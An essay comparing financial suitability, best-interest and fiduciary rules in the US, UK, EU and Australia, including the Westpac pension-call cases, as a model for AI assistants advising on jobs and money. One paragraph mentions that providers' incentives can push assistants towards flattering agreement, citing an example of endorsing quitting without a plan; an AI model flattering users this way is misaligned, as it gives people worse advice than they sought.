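# Suitability duties from financial regulation as a model for AI life advice

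## Suitability rules and AI life advice: the background

A suitability duty is a legal duty to recommend only what the adviser has good reason to think fits the particular client. Financial regulators in many countries impose this duty, or a stricter one, on people who recommend investments, and require them to find out about the client first. AI assistants (general-purpose conversational systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) now answer questions about jobs, medical treatment, pensions and divorce, where a bad recommendation can harm a person as much as a bad investment can. Financial regulators have long tried to specify what an adviser must know before recommending anything, so their rules are an obvious model to consider.

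If a user says she hates her job and asks whether to quit, a sensible answer depends on things she hasn't mentioned. She could probably afford to quit with eight months of living expenses in the bank, but probably not with two weeks' worth. A signed offer elsewhere would change the advice a great deal, as would a work visa that lapses when the job ends, a child on the employer's health insurance, a bonus due in three weeks, or a manager whose conduct might give her a legal claim. But if the job is making her ill, telling her to stay for the bonus could be bad advice. She may not know which of these facts matter, and an assistant that answers immediately is guessing at all of them.

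Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports on a sample of about 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026, filtered for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of them (6 per cent), someone asked what to do in their own life. Of these, 26 per cent were about careers and 11 per cent about personal finance.

### One sale under four duties

Suppose a broker has a 60-year-old customer with $100,000 to invest, a moderate tolerance for risk and seven years until retirement. The broker recommends a balanced fund of shares and bonds that charges 1.5 per cent a year. The same firm sells a nearly identical fund at 0.5 per cent, but the broker earns less commission on it. The customer would pay about $1,000 more a year for the more expensive fund and get nothing in return.

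A know-your-customer rule requires American brokerage firms to use reasonable diligence to learn the "essential facts" about every customer, both when opening an account and for as long as it lasts. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself, explained in the 2011 notice introducing the current version that the duty applies whether or not anyone makes a recommendation. The broker in the example has presumably met this duty, but the rule doesn't govern the choice between the two funds.

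The phrase "know your customer" has another, probably better-known meaning, the identity check that banks run to guard against money laundering. A firm can verify a customer's passport and home address without knowing whether the customer can afford to lose the money. The two meanings overlap in brokerage practice. The law firm Chapman describes know-your-customer diligence as checking a customer's identity along with investment history and objectives. For life advice, only the duty to learn about the client matters.

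The suitability duty begins when the broker recommends something. Under FINRA's *2111. Suitability*, the broker needs a reasonable basis to believe three things:

- that the product suits at least some investors;
- that it suits this customer, given the customer's investment profile (the recorded facts about their finances, aims and tolerance for risk);
- that a series of trades, taken together, is not excessive.

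The more expensive fund probably passes. A balanced fund is reasonable for a fairly cautious 60-year-old, and nothing in the customer's profile distinguishes this fund from the cheaper one. But FINRA also cites decisions holding that a recommendation must be consistent with the customer's best interests, and this one might fail that test if the price gap were large enough. According to the same decisions, the customer's agreement doesn't make an unsuitable recommendation suitable.

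A best-interest duty closes most of that gap. The US version is Regulation Best Interest, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule. The current text, in the eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, requires a broker to act in the retail customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation, without putting the broker's own interest first. The broker must weigh costs explicitly. The SEC's adopting release, *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), adds that brokers should consider reasonably available alternatives, though they need not always pick the cheapest. The broker in the example has no reason to recommend the 1.5 per cent fund other than the commission, so the sale fails the best-interest test.

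A fiduciary duty is a duty of loyalty and care owed by someone entrusted with another person's affairs. In the United States it binds investment advisers, who typically charge for ongoing advice, while brokers typically earn commission on transactions. An adviser, like a broker, would be in trouble for recommending a more expensive fund to earn extra pay, but their duties differ more after the recommendation. Suppose the client later divorces and retires at 62. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) gives retirement and a change in marital status as events that could oblige an adviser with an ongoing relationship to ask about the client's circumstances again. A broker under Regulation Best Interest has no such duty unless the broker has agreed to monitor the account.

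Brokerage firms face stricter requirements on conflicts of interest, in some respects, than investment advisers, who are fiduciaries. An adviser can often deal with a conflict by disclosing it fully and getting the client's informed consent. A brokerage firm must have policies to mitigate the incentives that tempt its individual brokers, and to eliminate sales contests and bonuses tied to selling particular securities within a limited period. Some commenters on the draft complained to the SEC that it was asking more of brokers than of fiduciaries.

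### How the rules developed

Read literally, the early American suitability rule did not require brokers to ask customers about their circumstances, which is the point that matters most for AI advice. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), a self-regulatory body that registered with the SEC in 1939, required its members to have reasonable grounds for thinking a recommendation suitable on the basis of the "facts, if any, disclosed by such customer". The New York Stock Exchange had a know-your-customer rule, Rule 405, but Fishman (1966), in *Broker-Dealer Obligations to Customers*, noted that people had only recently begun to read a suitability requirement into it. Fishman judged that the NASD rule had failed as an ethical standard. Through 1961, the association had brought only 35 proceedings under it.

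By the mid-1960s, the SEC had imposed a duty to ask on firms selling one unusual kind of package, in which a customer bought mutual fund shares, pledged them for a loan, and used the loan to pay for life insurance. The seller had to obtain information about the customer's financial situation and needs, reasonably determine that the whole arrangement was suitable, and provide a written statement of the basis for that conclusion. According to Fishman, the duty applied even when a sophisticated customer wanted to ignore an unfavourable recommendation. The SEC received only one letter objecting to the suitability requirement when it put the rule out for comment.

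The case that lawyers usually cite from this period, the Second Circuit's *Hanly v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1969), is about the other half of the problem, knowing the product. Five salesmen had promoted the stock of U.S. Sonics, a maker of electronic devices that was insolvent throughout the period of the sales. One told customers it would make Xerox "look like a standstill". None of them passed on what they knew about the company's finances. The SEC barred all five from the industry, one for only 60 days, and the court upheld the orders. It reasoned that a salesman who recommends a stock implies that the recommendation rests on a reasonable investigation, and that one who lacks essential information must disclose this and the risks that come with it. The missing information in *Hanly* was about a company. The same reasoning could also apply to missing information about a client,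 though the court did not need to address that question.

The law on investment advisers developed separately. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that advisers were fiduciaries under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Yet Hazen points out in *Are Existing Stock Broker Standards Sufficient?* that the word "fiduciary" did not appear in the Act.

FINRA's Rule 2111 replaced the NASD's suitability rule on 9 July 2012. The NASD rule had already required brokers to make some effort to gather information about customers, and Rule 2111 tightened that duty. It dropped the words "if any", required brokers to use reasonable diligence to ascertain the customer's profile, and added age, investment experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance to the list of facts to look for.

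By then Congress had reopened the question of whether brokers should be fiduciaries. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, left the decision to the SEC. Hazen thought that merely declaring brokers fiduciaries would add little except confusion, because the law already imposed fiduciary or near-fiduciary obligations on brokers who did more than execute orders. A majority of the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee later disagreed about the label and wanted the Commission to explicitly call the best-interest obligation a fiduciary duty.

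The SEC declined, mainly because of concerns about access and cost. It cited the effects of a 2016 rule in which the Department of Labor tried to extend fiduciary status to more people advising on retirement savings, and which an appeals court later struck down. In a study for the securities industry's trade association, 53 per cent of 21 participating firms had eliminated or reduced access to brokerage advice. This evidence is thin, because the sample was small and the rule imposed costs on the firms surveyed. But loss of access to advice is a serious concern, and more so for AI assistants, because many of their users have no other adviser. The SEC settled on Regulation Best Interest, which brokers had to follow from 30 June 2020 (Vedder Price, *The New Standards for Investor Protection*, 2019).

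Legislators elsewhere wrote comparable duties into statute. The European Union's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, now in its second version (MiFID II), requires a firm giving investment advice to collect information about the client and recommend what is suitable. The United Kingdom carried those requirements into its regulator's handbook and kept them after leaving the EU. Australia adopted a best-interest duty for personal financial advice to retail clients.

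### Which rule applies today

In the United States, the duty that applies depends on who is advising. FINRA no longer applies Rule 2111 to recommendations covered by Regulation Best Interest, so the rule now mainly governs recommendations to institutions and other customers who don't meet the regulation's definition of a retail customer. Rule 2111 remains the clearest statement of what suitability means, so its limited scope is easy to miss.

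| Place and adviser | Rule in force | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| US broker, retail customer | Regulation Best Interest | Best interest, at the time of the recommendation |
| US broker, other customers | FINRA Rule 2111 | Suitability |
| US investment adviser | Investment Advisers Act of 1940 | Fiduciary, across the whole relationship |
| EU investment firm | MiFID II, through national law | Suitability |
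| UK adviser | Conduct of Business Sourcebook, chapters 9 and 9A | Suitability |
| Australian adviser, personal advice to a retail client | Corporations Act | Best interest |

Both European regimes are being revised. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has one chapter of suitability rules for insurance-based investments and products that fall under the MiFID rules, and another for everything else. It has proposed merging them into a single chapter, 9C, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Comments closed on 22 May 2026, and the FCA expected to publish a policy statement at the end of the year, according to its consultation page, *Simplifying the pensions and investment advice rules*.

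EU negotiators reached a provisional deal in December 2025 on a package that revises MiFID II, the European Commission announced. The Council endorsed the final text in June 2026, and Matheson's *The Retail Investment Strategy* gave September as the indicative date for Parliament's vote. Most of the new provisions would apply 30 months after publication, and the law firm Linklaters estimated that they would take effect around the second quarter of 2029. For now, advice from EU firms still falls under the existing MiFID II rules.

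### The problem behind the rules

A broker knows what a product costs, how it can lose money and how quickly the owner could turn it back into cash, while the client knows about the mortgage, the shaky marriage and how badly a loss would hurt. Judging whether the product suits the client requires both kinds of knowledge. Fishman took it as generally accepted that nobody can choose an investment sensibly without knowing its owner's needs and goals.

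The suitability rule moves responsibility for a bad match between customer and product from the customer to the broker. Fishman gave two reasons for doubting that it is enough for brokers to disclose everything about a product and leave the matching to the customer. First, disclosure doesn't stop brokers from talking people into things. He cited a 1956 case in which a dealer urged a highly speculative security on customers he knew had limited means. Second, the public relies on brokers' superior skill, and brokers encourage that reliance.

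The general suitability rule is somewhat paternalistic, but it applies only to recommendations. A customer can still order a terrible stock as long as the broker didn't recommend it.

Commissions make these problems worse, because a broker may earn more from a poor match than from a good one, or earn something from a sale when the best advice was to do nothing. The SEC defines a conflict of interest as any interest that might incline a broker "consciously or unconsciously" to make a recommendation that is not disinterested, so a broker who sincerely believes in the product can still have one.

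An AI assistant has almost the same information problem as a broker. It can draw on a great deal of general knowledge about notice periods, severance pay and health insurance, but its only evidence of which apply to a user is what she has typed, plus any earlier conversations it can access. If anything, it starts with less information than a broker, who at least has an account form. Users can also come to rely on it, much as investors rely on brokers, and a fluent, confident answer doesn't show how little information about their situation it was based on.

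The parallel is much weaker for the profit motive, because no assistant earns a commission when somebody resigns. The provider, meaning the company that offers the assistant, does benefit when users like the answers and come back, and that can favour agreement over good advice. Anthropic gives agreeing that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call" as an example of the flattery it tries to train out. This incentive pushes each user towards whatever she was already leaning towards, rather than pushing every customer towards the same product as a commission does. That makes it harder to spot from outside, and a ban on sales contests would not address it.

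Being software would not exempt an assistant from the financial rules. FINRA told brokers in 2011 that it makes no difference under the suitability rule whether a person or a computer program initiated a communication, and the SEC holds automated "robo-advisers" to the same fiduciary duty as human advisers. The question about quitting falls outside those rules because they cover securities and investment advice, and she is asking about a job.

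## When the duty starts: information, general advice and recommendations

Suitability and best-interest duties begin when someone makes a recommendation. A pension company can explain what a transfer is without knowing anything about its customers, but before telling a customer to transfer, it needs grounds for thinking that she should. Firms therefore have a reason to give information rather than recommendations, and American, British and Australian authorities have drawn the line between the two in different places.

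### The American test

FINRA has never defined "recommendation", saying that a definition would raise too many complications without the facts of a particular case. Instead it gives firms principles, the main one being whether a customer would reasonably take a message, given its content, context and presentation, as a suggestion to act or refrain from acting. The broker's intent doesn't decide the question. The more closely a broker tailors a message to one customer and one security, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation. Several messages can also add up to a recommendation when none of them would count alone. For example, a broker might praise the battery industry on Monday, mention a particular battery maker on Tuesday and send an order form on Wednesday.

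A broker can't disclaim the duty, but general education is exempt. FINRA lets a firm suggest a split between shares, bonds and cash without triggering the duty if the split comes from a model that follows generally accepted investment theory, and the firm discloses the important assumptions and names no particular securities. As the suggested categories get narrower, the firm gets closer to recommending securities. Marketing material by itself doesn't ordinarily count as a recommendation.

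Advice to do nothing can be a recommendation too. A broker who explicitly tells a customer to hold a stock must have grounds for that advice, even if the customer bought the stock elsewhere and later moved it into the account. A broker who says nothing about the stock has not made a recommendation. FINRA gives the example of a customer who is moving out of an employer's retirement account and asks a call centre whether she can keep her investments at the firm. A clerk who says yes has told her what is possible without recommending that she hold anything. Similarly, an AI that tells the user who hates her job to "stay where you are" is making a recommendation, just as it would be if it told her to quit. It is only giving her information if it says "your contract lets you stay until June".

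FINRA wrote this guidance before Regulation Best Interest. The SEC took the same approach to "recommendation" when it adopted that regulation in 2019, but added that if a broker has agreed to monitor an account, silence counts as a recommendation to hold.

The suitability rule covers only recommended trades, so in one disciplinary case a FINRA panel excluded the customer's own trades when it assessed whether a broker had traded an account excessively. A firm may therefore have no duty to warn a customer that an order contradicts everything in their know-your-customer file. However, if a broker trades without telling the customer, FINRA and the SEC treat the broker as having recommended the trade.

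### Newsletters and hotlines

American law also leaves out publishers, even when they tell readers exactly what to buy. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory firm until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration because of his criminal convictions, which included misappropriating a client's money and tampering with evidence to cover up a fraud. Lowe kept publishing newsletters that advised readers to buy, sell or hold specific stocks. The main one's circulation ranged from 3,000 to 19,000 subscribers. The SEC went to court to stop him.

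The Supreme Court ruled against the SEC in Lowe v. SEC. The Investment Advisers Act's definition of an adviser excludes the publisher of any "bona fide" financial publication of general and regular circulation, and the Court read "bona fide" as meaning genuine, so Lowe's record didn't disqualify his newsletters. The Court concluded that Congress had mainly wanted to regulate personalised advice and was wary of licensing the press. The newsletters discussed particular stocks, but they went to anyone who paid and took no account of any reader's portfolio or needs.

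Lowe's newsletter also advertised a telephone hotline. The trial court had barred him from giving subscribers information by telephone, by individual letter or in person, and he didn't contest the ruling that he couldn't run a hotline for personalised advice. He could therefore publish his opinion of a stock to thousands of readers, but couldn't discuss it with a reader who phoned about her own savings.

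A conversation with an AI assistant looks much more like the hotline than a newsletter, because each person describes a situation and receives a reply to it. This is true even though the assistant may produce nearly the same words for thousands of people.

### The British and European test

The British and European rules turn on the idea of a "personal recommendation". In *PERG 8.30B Personal recommendations*, the FCA draws on guidance from the EU's securities regulators, so the two versions are close. A personal recommendation must meet four conditions:

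- a firm makes it to someone as an investor or potential investor, or as an investor's agent;
- it is a recommendation to buy, sell, hold or do something similar with a particular investment;
- the firm either presents it as suitable for that person or bases it on their circumstances;
- the firm does not issue it exclusively to the public.

The FCA's glossary entry for *personal recommendation* also applies the last two conditions to advice on transferring pension benefits. "You should hold more shares" fails the second condition because it isn't about a particular investment. The FCA calls this kind of advice "generic advice".

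Because the third condition is an either/or, a firm can meet it by presenting a product as suitable, even if it knows nothing about the customer and never uses the word "suitable". The FCA's example is a list of investments with one highlighted by the phrase "people like you tend to buy this product". The condition is met even if the product is in fact unsuitable, or the firm privately thinks it is.

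A firm can also be treated as having considered a customer's circumstances when it ignored them. If she has described her finances and could reasonably expect the firm to use that information, the FCA treats any recommendation that follows as based on it. This is more likely when she returns through the same channel for a similar service. It is unlikely when she gave the firm her details for a mortgage and now buys shares through its execution-only website, which carries out orders without advising. An assistant that remembers past conversations is closer to the first case.

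The FCA has also considered websites that filter products. If a customer ticks "low risk" and the site shows every low-risk product the firm sells, the site is only an index, which the firm could have printed on paper. The firm is probably making a personal recommendation if its site collects a large range of personal information and combines it in a complicated way, or if the site suggests what percentage of the customer's money to put in each product. The firm can't then rely on the exception for advice to the public just because anyone can visit the site, since each result is tailored to one visitor and only that visitor sees it.

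Disclaimers count for slightly more here than in the United States. A firm can help keep a simple filter outside the definition by explaining clearly and prominently that it isn't judging suitability and that the customer may end up with something unsuitable. A line of boilerplate probably isn't enough, and no disclaimer is likely to protect a firm that tells customers a product would suit their needs.

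### Westpac's courtesy calls

Australian law starts from a broader category, "financial product advice". This covers recommendations and opinions that are meant to influence a decision about a financial product, or could reasonably be taken that way. The advice is "personal" if the provider has considered at least one of the client's objectives, financial situation and needs, or if a reasonable person might expect the provider to have done so. All other advice is "general". A firm giving general advice to an ordinary consumer must warn that it hasn't taken the person's circumstances into account. A firm giving personal advice must act in the client's best interests and usually provide a written statement of the advice and its basis.

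Two subsidiaries of the bank Westpac ran pension funds and were licensed to give general advice only. Between 2013 and 2016 they campaigned, largely by telephone, to persuade members to transfer in pension savings they held elsewhere. According to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the campaign increased the money they managed by almost A$650 million.

The calls followed a script with four phases, which the courts summarised as open, gather, present and close. The caller said it was a "quick courtesy call" to help with the member's pension, and warned early on that everything discussed would be general and wouldn't take into account the member's personal financial needs. The caller then asked why the member wanted to combine accounts. When one member mentioned fees and convenience, the caller replied that these were the "two main reasons our clients do like to bring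 their supers together" ("super" is short for superannuation, Australian pension savings). Westpac called this technique "social proofing". Finally, the caller offered to move the money during the call, which required only the member's tax file number.

The callers had been warned in training not to recommend anything. They also didn't mention exit charges, or the life insurance that a member might lose by closing an old account. The promised saving on fees was uncertain too. One of the appeal judges, O'Bryan, pointed out that a member could end up paying more if the old fund charged a flat fee and Westpac charged a percentage. In an invented example, a member with A$40,000 who had been paying a flat fee of A$100 a year would pay A$400 a year in an account charging 1 per cent.

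ASIC sued over calls to 15 members. The trial judge found in 2018 that the advice was general, because of the warning, because the service was free, and because the callers obviously knew little about the members' finances. The Federal Court of Australia's appeal judges unanimously reversed that finding for 14 of the 15 members in *Australian Securities and Investment Commission v Westpac Securities Administration Limited* (2019).

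O'Bryan accepted that the callers hadn't considered anyone's circumstances. They made much the same pitch whatever the member said. The case therefore depended on what a reasonable member might have expected, and O'Bryan weighed eight factors. Five favoured ASIC: the decision was important, the members were existing customers, their fund held the money on trust for them, the callers asked members for their reasons and approved of the answers, and the callers urged them to act. The other three, which were the warning, the lack of a fee and the callers' evident ignorance, weighed against ASIC but did not outweigh the first five.

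The High Court of Australia dismissed Westpac's final appeal in *Westpac Securities Administration Ltd v Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2021). Westpac argued that "considered" meant actively evaluated everything relevant to the decision. The judges held that it meant only "took account of", and that one objective was enough. One of the five judges, Gordon, also stressed that the word "might" required only a reasonable possibility, not a probability, that members would expect such consideration.

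Westpac's best argument was probably that everybody wants lower fees and less paperwork, so advice that assumes these aims isn't personal. O'Bryan had some sympathy with it, agreeing with the trial judge that a universal aim, such as a pension that is easier to manage, wasn't a personal objective. Four of the five High Court judges rejected the argument outright, reasoning that an objective the caller has drawn out of a particular member is that member's objective, however many other people share it.

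The same four judges thought the disclaimer changed neither the character of the recommendation nor what members would expect, because the callers went straight on to ask about members' aims. The fifth, Gordon, noted that the callers gave the warning only once, at the start, and never encouraged members to get personal advice before deciding. O'Bryan had called the warning an important factor, but thought a member could lose sight of it as the call went on. A warning next to the recommendation would presumably have counted for more. An assistant that begins with "I'm not a financial adviser", asks three questions about the user's savings and then tells her what to do follows roughly the same order as Westpac's script.

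In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Securities Administration Limited* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia ordered Westpac to pay a penalty of A$10.5 million, or A$750,000 for each of the 14 members. Westpac didn't oppose it. The callers had spoken to about 95,682 members in all. O'Bryan, an appeal judge who also set the penalty, found that the script was inherently likely to produce personal advice. Jagot, another appeal judge, had said Westpac was trying to do indirectly what it rightly thought it couldn't do directly.

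### The incentive not to ask

If duties start only when a firm considers a client's circumstances, the firm can avoid them by not asking. The Australian government noticed this problem in 2001, while the bill was still in parliament. The original text defined personal advice by reference to all three of a client's "objectives, financial situation and needs". In its explanatory memorandum, the government warned that a firm could tell a client that a product fitted her needs and still avoid the duties because it had never looked at her finances. The amendment inserted "one or more of" before the list, so that considering any one of the three was enough.

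That covers a firm that skips one of the three subjects, but a firm that skips all three can still fall under the reasonable-expectation test. Gordon wrote that advisers can't escape their obligations by failing to consider a client's circumstances. But this is true only where something about the exchange would lead the client to expect the adviser to consider them. Westpac's callers helped create that expectation by asking questions, and then ignored the answers.

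Suppose Westpac's callers had asked no questions, and had only described the transfer service, posted a form, and said at the start and end of the call that Westpac knew nothing about the member's other accounts. Allsop, the third appeal judge, suggested that Westpac might have avoided giving personal advice if members had been able to think the offer over and accept later. Members would have been better off without the pressure. But someone with valuable life insurance in an old fund could still have signed the form and lost that insurance, and Westpac would have been legally safer for never having mentioned it.

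Australia partly fills this gap with a separate duty on licensed firms to act efficiently, honestly and fairly. The trial judge found that Westpac had breached this duty even though she thought its advice was only general, and the Federal Court of Australia upheld that finding on appeal. The breach was that Westpac pushed people to decide on the phone, when nobody could sensibly decide without looking at their own circumstances and the details of their funds. That reasoning might not apply to a firm that asked customers nothing and didn't push them to decide.

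The British definition closes part of the gap. A firm that asks no questions but tells a customer that a fund is the best option for them has still made a personal recommendation. A firm that tells a customer "this fund is cheap and well run" has a decent argument that it hasn't, although it may still be giving regulated advice in a wider sense. The website guidance also gives firms some reason to ask fewer questions. The FCA denies that considering few factors is enough by itself to keep a site outside the definition, but a site that asks one question about risk can be a mere index, while one that asks twenty questions about the customer's life almost certainly can't.

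The American test works best. The duty depends on how the customer would take the message, so a broker who rings a stranger and says "buy this stock" has made a recommendation, even though he knows nothing about her. FINRA treats a broker's failure to understand the customer as a violation in its own right, so ignorance is no defence. A firm whose message is close to being a recommendation still has some incentive to stay vague, because tailoring the message makes it more likely to count as one.

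None of the three tests can stop a firm from declining to help. Financial Planning Today's *New FCA guidance aims to clarify personal recommendations* (2015) reports that the FCA found what it described as a small number of examples of firms holding back products because they were unsure where the boundary lay, or being overly cautious about giving out information. Still, a badly drawn trigger can let someone give confident advice without asking about a person's circumstances, or deter them from giving a useful answer.

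### Five replies to one pension question

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant that she is 54, has 60,000 in a pension from a former job and is paying two sets of fees, and asks whether she should move the old pension into her current one. The table applies the wording of the three tests to five possible replies. It only interprets the definitions and makes no legal finding about any provider. It assumes that the provider is a regulated firm and that the rules cover both pensions, and it leaves aside whether these laws apply to general-purpose assistants.

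| Reply | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A transfer moves the value of one pension into another." | Information | Information | Information |
| "Before deciding, compare charges, exit penalties, guarantees and any life insurance." | Education | Information | Information, or general advice at most |
| "Having one pension instead of two often saves on fees." | Probably not a recommendation | Probably not a personal recommendation | Advice, and arguably personal |
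| "People in your position usually combine their pensions, and it would end the double fees." | Recommendation | Personal recommendation | Personal advice |
| "Transfer it now." | Recommendation | Probably a personal recommendation | Probably personal advice |

The definition is easy to classify as information. The checklist is nearly as easy, provided it is balanced. If the assistant listed only the advantages of a transfer, the reply would start to look like an opinion in favour of transferring.

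The remark about saving on fees is the hardest to classify. O'Bryan used almost the same sentence as an example of an opinion that isn't, by itself, a recommendation. In Australia an opinion can still be financial product advice. This user has just complained about paying two sets of fees, so she might reasonably expect the assistant to have considered that. An American or British regulator would probably look for something closer to urging the user to act, though answering "should I?" with only "often saves on fees" comes close to that.

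The fourth reply combines the FCA's "people like you" example with Westpac's social proofing, and it meets all three tests. Adding "this is not financial advice" would make no difference in the United States and probably none in Britain. In Australia, the disclaimer would be one factor against the reply meeting the test, as would the fact that the assistant is free and, unlike Westpac, doesn't hold the user's pension on trust.

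"Transfer it now" contains nothing about the user, but it probably falls in the same category, because she gave her age, her savings and her complaint about fees before the assistant answered. If she had asked only "should I transfer my old pension?", the American result would be the same, since the reply would still be a plain suggestion to act. The British result would probably be the same too, because a "yes" to "should I?" implies that the transfer suits the person asking. The Australian result would be much less certain. She would have little reason to expect that the assistant had considered her aims or finances, because she would have told it nothing about them and it would not have asked.

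## Which facts an adviser must collect, and what follows if the client withholds them

American, European and Australian rules require advisers to collect mostly the same facts before recommending anything, but they differ on what happens if the client withholds them. Depending on the country and the product, the adviser may be allowed to proceed on what is known, required to add a warning, or forbidden to recommend anything.

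### The list of facts

FINRA's *2090. Know Your Customer* requires a firm to learn less about the customer than its name suggests. It defines the "essential facts" about a customer as those the firm needs to service the account effectively, follow any special instructions for handling it, understand who has authority to act for the customer, and comply with the law. Only the last purpose is likely to cover the customer's debts, and only because some other rule requires the firm to ask about them.

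The list relevant to advice is in FINRA's suitability rule, which has nine facts plus anything else the customer discloses in connection with the recommendation. FINRA has offered definitions of the last three facts in the table. The table's other explanations come from ordinary financial planning.

| Fact | How it can change the advice |
|---|---|
| Age | A client of 62 has fewer working years than a client of 32 in which to make up a loss. |
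| Other investments | Someone whose savings are all in bank shares probably shouldn't buy more of them. |
| Financial situation and needs | Income, savings and debts determine how large a loss the client could survive. |
| Tax status | A tax-free bond is worth little to someone who pays no tax. |
| Investment objectives | A client who needs income now may want different products from one who wants growth. |
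| Investment experience | A novice may not understand how a complicated product can lose money. |
| Time horizon | Money for a house next year can't wait for a market to recover. |
| Liquidity needs | A client who may need cash quickly should avoid products that are slow or expensive to sell. |
| Risk tolerance | Some clients will accept a chance of losing money in return for a higher possible gain, and others won't. |

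British and European rules group much the same facts under three headings. The FCA's *COBS 9A Suitability*, the chapter for products under the MiFID rules, requires a firm to learn about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation, and investment objectives. The client's financial situation covers, where relevant, the source and size of regular income, assets such as cash and property, and regular financial commitments.

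The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's securities regulator, also expects firms to consider clients' personal circumstances. ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) include marital status, for example, because a client may not have the legal right to commit assets shared with a partner. A new baby, a child about to start university or an insecure job can also change how much a client can afford to lose.

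FINRA describes risk tolerance as a customer's "ability and willingness" to lose money, but European rules separate the two. Willingness is risk tolerance in the narrower sense, and ability is capacity for loss, meaning how much a person could lose without serious harm to their way of life. A widow who enjoys speculating but lives off her savings has a high risk tolerance and a low capacity for loss, which an adviser would miss by asking only about her attitude to risk. Rule 2111 partly covers capacity for loss elsewhere, by forbidding a broker to make a recommendation without a reasonable basis to believe that the customer can afford to follow it.

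### Reasonable diligence

An American broker must use "reasonable diligence" to obtain and analyse all nine facts. FINRA accepts that asking the customer is ordinarily enough. The broker can generally rely on the answers unless the questions were seriously confusing or misleading, the customer shows clear signs of diminished capacity, or some other "red flag" suggests that the information is wrong. If a customer chooses two objectives that seem to conflict, the firm should find out what she wants.

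A broker can leave out one of the nine facts only if they have a reasonable basis, "documented with specificity", to believe that it is irrelevant in the particular case. A firm can document this once for a whole category of customers. For example, it might record that age is irrelevant when the customer is a company, or that liquidity needs are irrelevant when the firm will recommend only investments that are easy to sell.

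Rule 2111 contains no other explicit documentation requirement. A broker generally doesn't have to write down why they recommended shares in a large, established company, but must record the reason if they decide not to ask about tax status. Requiring a record here is sensible because, without one, a reviewer can't tell whether the broker judged the question irrelevant or never thought of it.

Brokers don't have to ask customers whether there is anything else they should know, although FINRA considers it better practice to gather as much relevant information as possible. Such an open question has limited value. The user who hates her job, for example, might not mention her visa unless asked about it.

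### Matching the questions to the advice

The American list is the starting point for every recommendation, whereas in Britain and the EU the firm decides how much to ask based on the service it offers. This principle comes from Article 54 of the EU's delegated regulation under MiFID II, and the FCA's handbook has almost the same wording.

ESMA says that how much information a firm should collect depends on the product, the scope of the advice and the client. If a product is risky or hard to resell, the firm may need full details of the client's finances, including whether her income is permanent, any restrictions on her assets and any commitments she plans to take on. A client who wants advice on all her investments should expect more questions than one who wants advice on a small part of them. Firms should usually collect more information from first-time investors and from people who may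 be vulnerable, such as some older clients. They can collect less from professional investors, whom they may assume to have the necessary knowledge.

A firm can vary how much information it collects, but its advice must always meet the same standard of suitability, so even a quick, cheap service must ask for whatever facts its recommendation depends on. Ellis reported in *FCA: Firms may have to consider existing investments in streamlined advice* that the FCA lets firms decide what information they need for advice of limited scope, but that they sometimes have to consider what the client already owns. They must always do so when advising a client to switch investments, because they must be able to show that the benefits outweigh the costs.

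British and EU firms may rely on what a client tells them unless they know, or ought to know, that it is manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete. But they must do more beforehand than an American broker. They must take reasonable steps to make the answers reliable, including telling clients why accuracy matters, asking questions clients are likely to understand and looking for obvious inconsistencies. They also must not encourage clients to withhold information.

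If a client's profile changes to allow more risk a few days before she buys a risky product, someone at the firm may have persuaded her to change her answers so that the product would fit. ESMA suggests that firms check for such changes and refer them to their compliance staff.

Sometimes the person answering the adviser's questions doesn't own the money. If a son manages his mother's savings under a power of attorney, the FCA requires the firm to consider the mother's finances and objectives but the son's knowledge and experience.

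### A client who won't discuss her debts

Suppose a 62-year-old wants an income from a lump sum of 200,000. She tells the adviser her age, income, savings and goals, but says her debts are private. The adviser is considering a product that pays 5 per cent a year, or 10,000, and charges 7 per cent on any money she withdraws early.

If she has no debts, the product may be a reasonable choice. But if she owes 60,000 on credit cards at 20 per cent, she pays 12,000 a year in interest, which is more than the whole lump sum would earn. Ignoring tax, she would be 9,000 a year better off if she paid off the cards and invested the remaining 140,000. If she bought the product first and later withdrew 60,000 to pay off the cards, she would be charged 4,200.

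In the United States, a broker who asks a client about her debts and gets no answer has probably been diligent enough, but can't assume that she has none. FINRA requires the firm to consider carefully whether it understands her well enough without that information, and allows it to make a recommendation if it does. FINRA wrote this guidance for Rule 2111, but the stricter Regulation Best Interest would govern a sale to her, so a recommendation made without the information would be at least as hard to justify.

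In the European Union, a firm that doesn't obtain the necessary information must not recommend anything. What counts as necessary is flexible, however. In *Suitability and appropriateness* (2016), the regulator ESMA accepted that a firm can, in limited situations, advise a client who discloses only some of her assets, provided that she gives comprehensive information about her liabilities. The firm must then state in its written report to her that it worked from partial information.

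The 62-year-old might therefore have been able to keep quiet about a holiday home, but not about the credit card debt she withheld. An undisclosed asset usually means that she can bear a loss better than the adviser thinks, while an undisclosed debt means that she can bear it less well. If the firm is also her bank, it may already know about a loan and can check what she says against its own records. Signing a waiver wouldn't solve the problem, because ESMA doesn't accept agreements that limit a firm's responsibility for assessing suitability.

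**United Kingdom.** The FCA's handbook contains the same ban on recommending without the required information, so the result is probably the same.

She could still buy the product without advice. Under the FCA's guidance, if she asks the firm to arrange the deal anyway, the firm should get her to confirm her instructions in writing. The firm may also have to check whether the product is appropriate for her, but that test concerns her knowledge and experience, so she could pass it while owing 60,000 on her credit cards.

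In Australia, the best-interest duty comes with a "safe harbour", a list of steps an adviser can take to show compliance. *Conduct and Disclosure in the Investment Advisory Process*, a chapter of an Australian textbook, gives the first step as identifying the client's objectives, financial situation and needs. The adviser must also make reasonable inquiries if relevant information is evidently incomplete.

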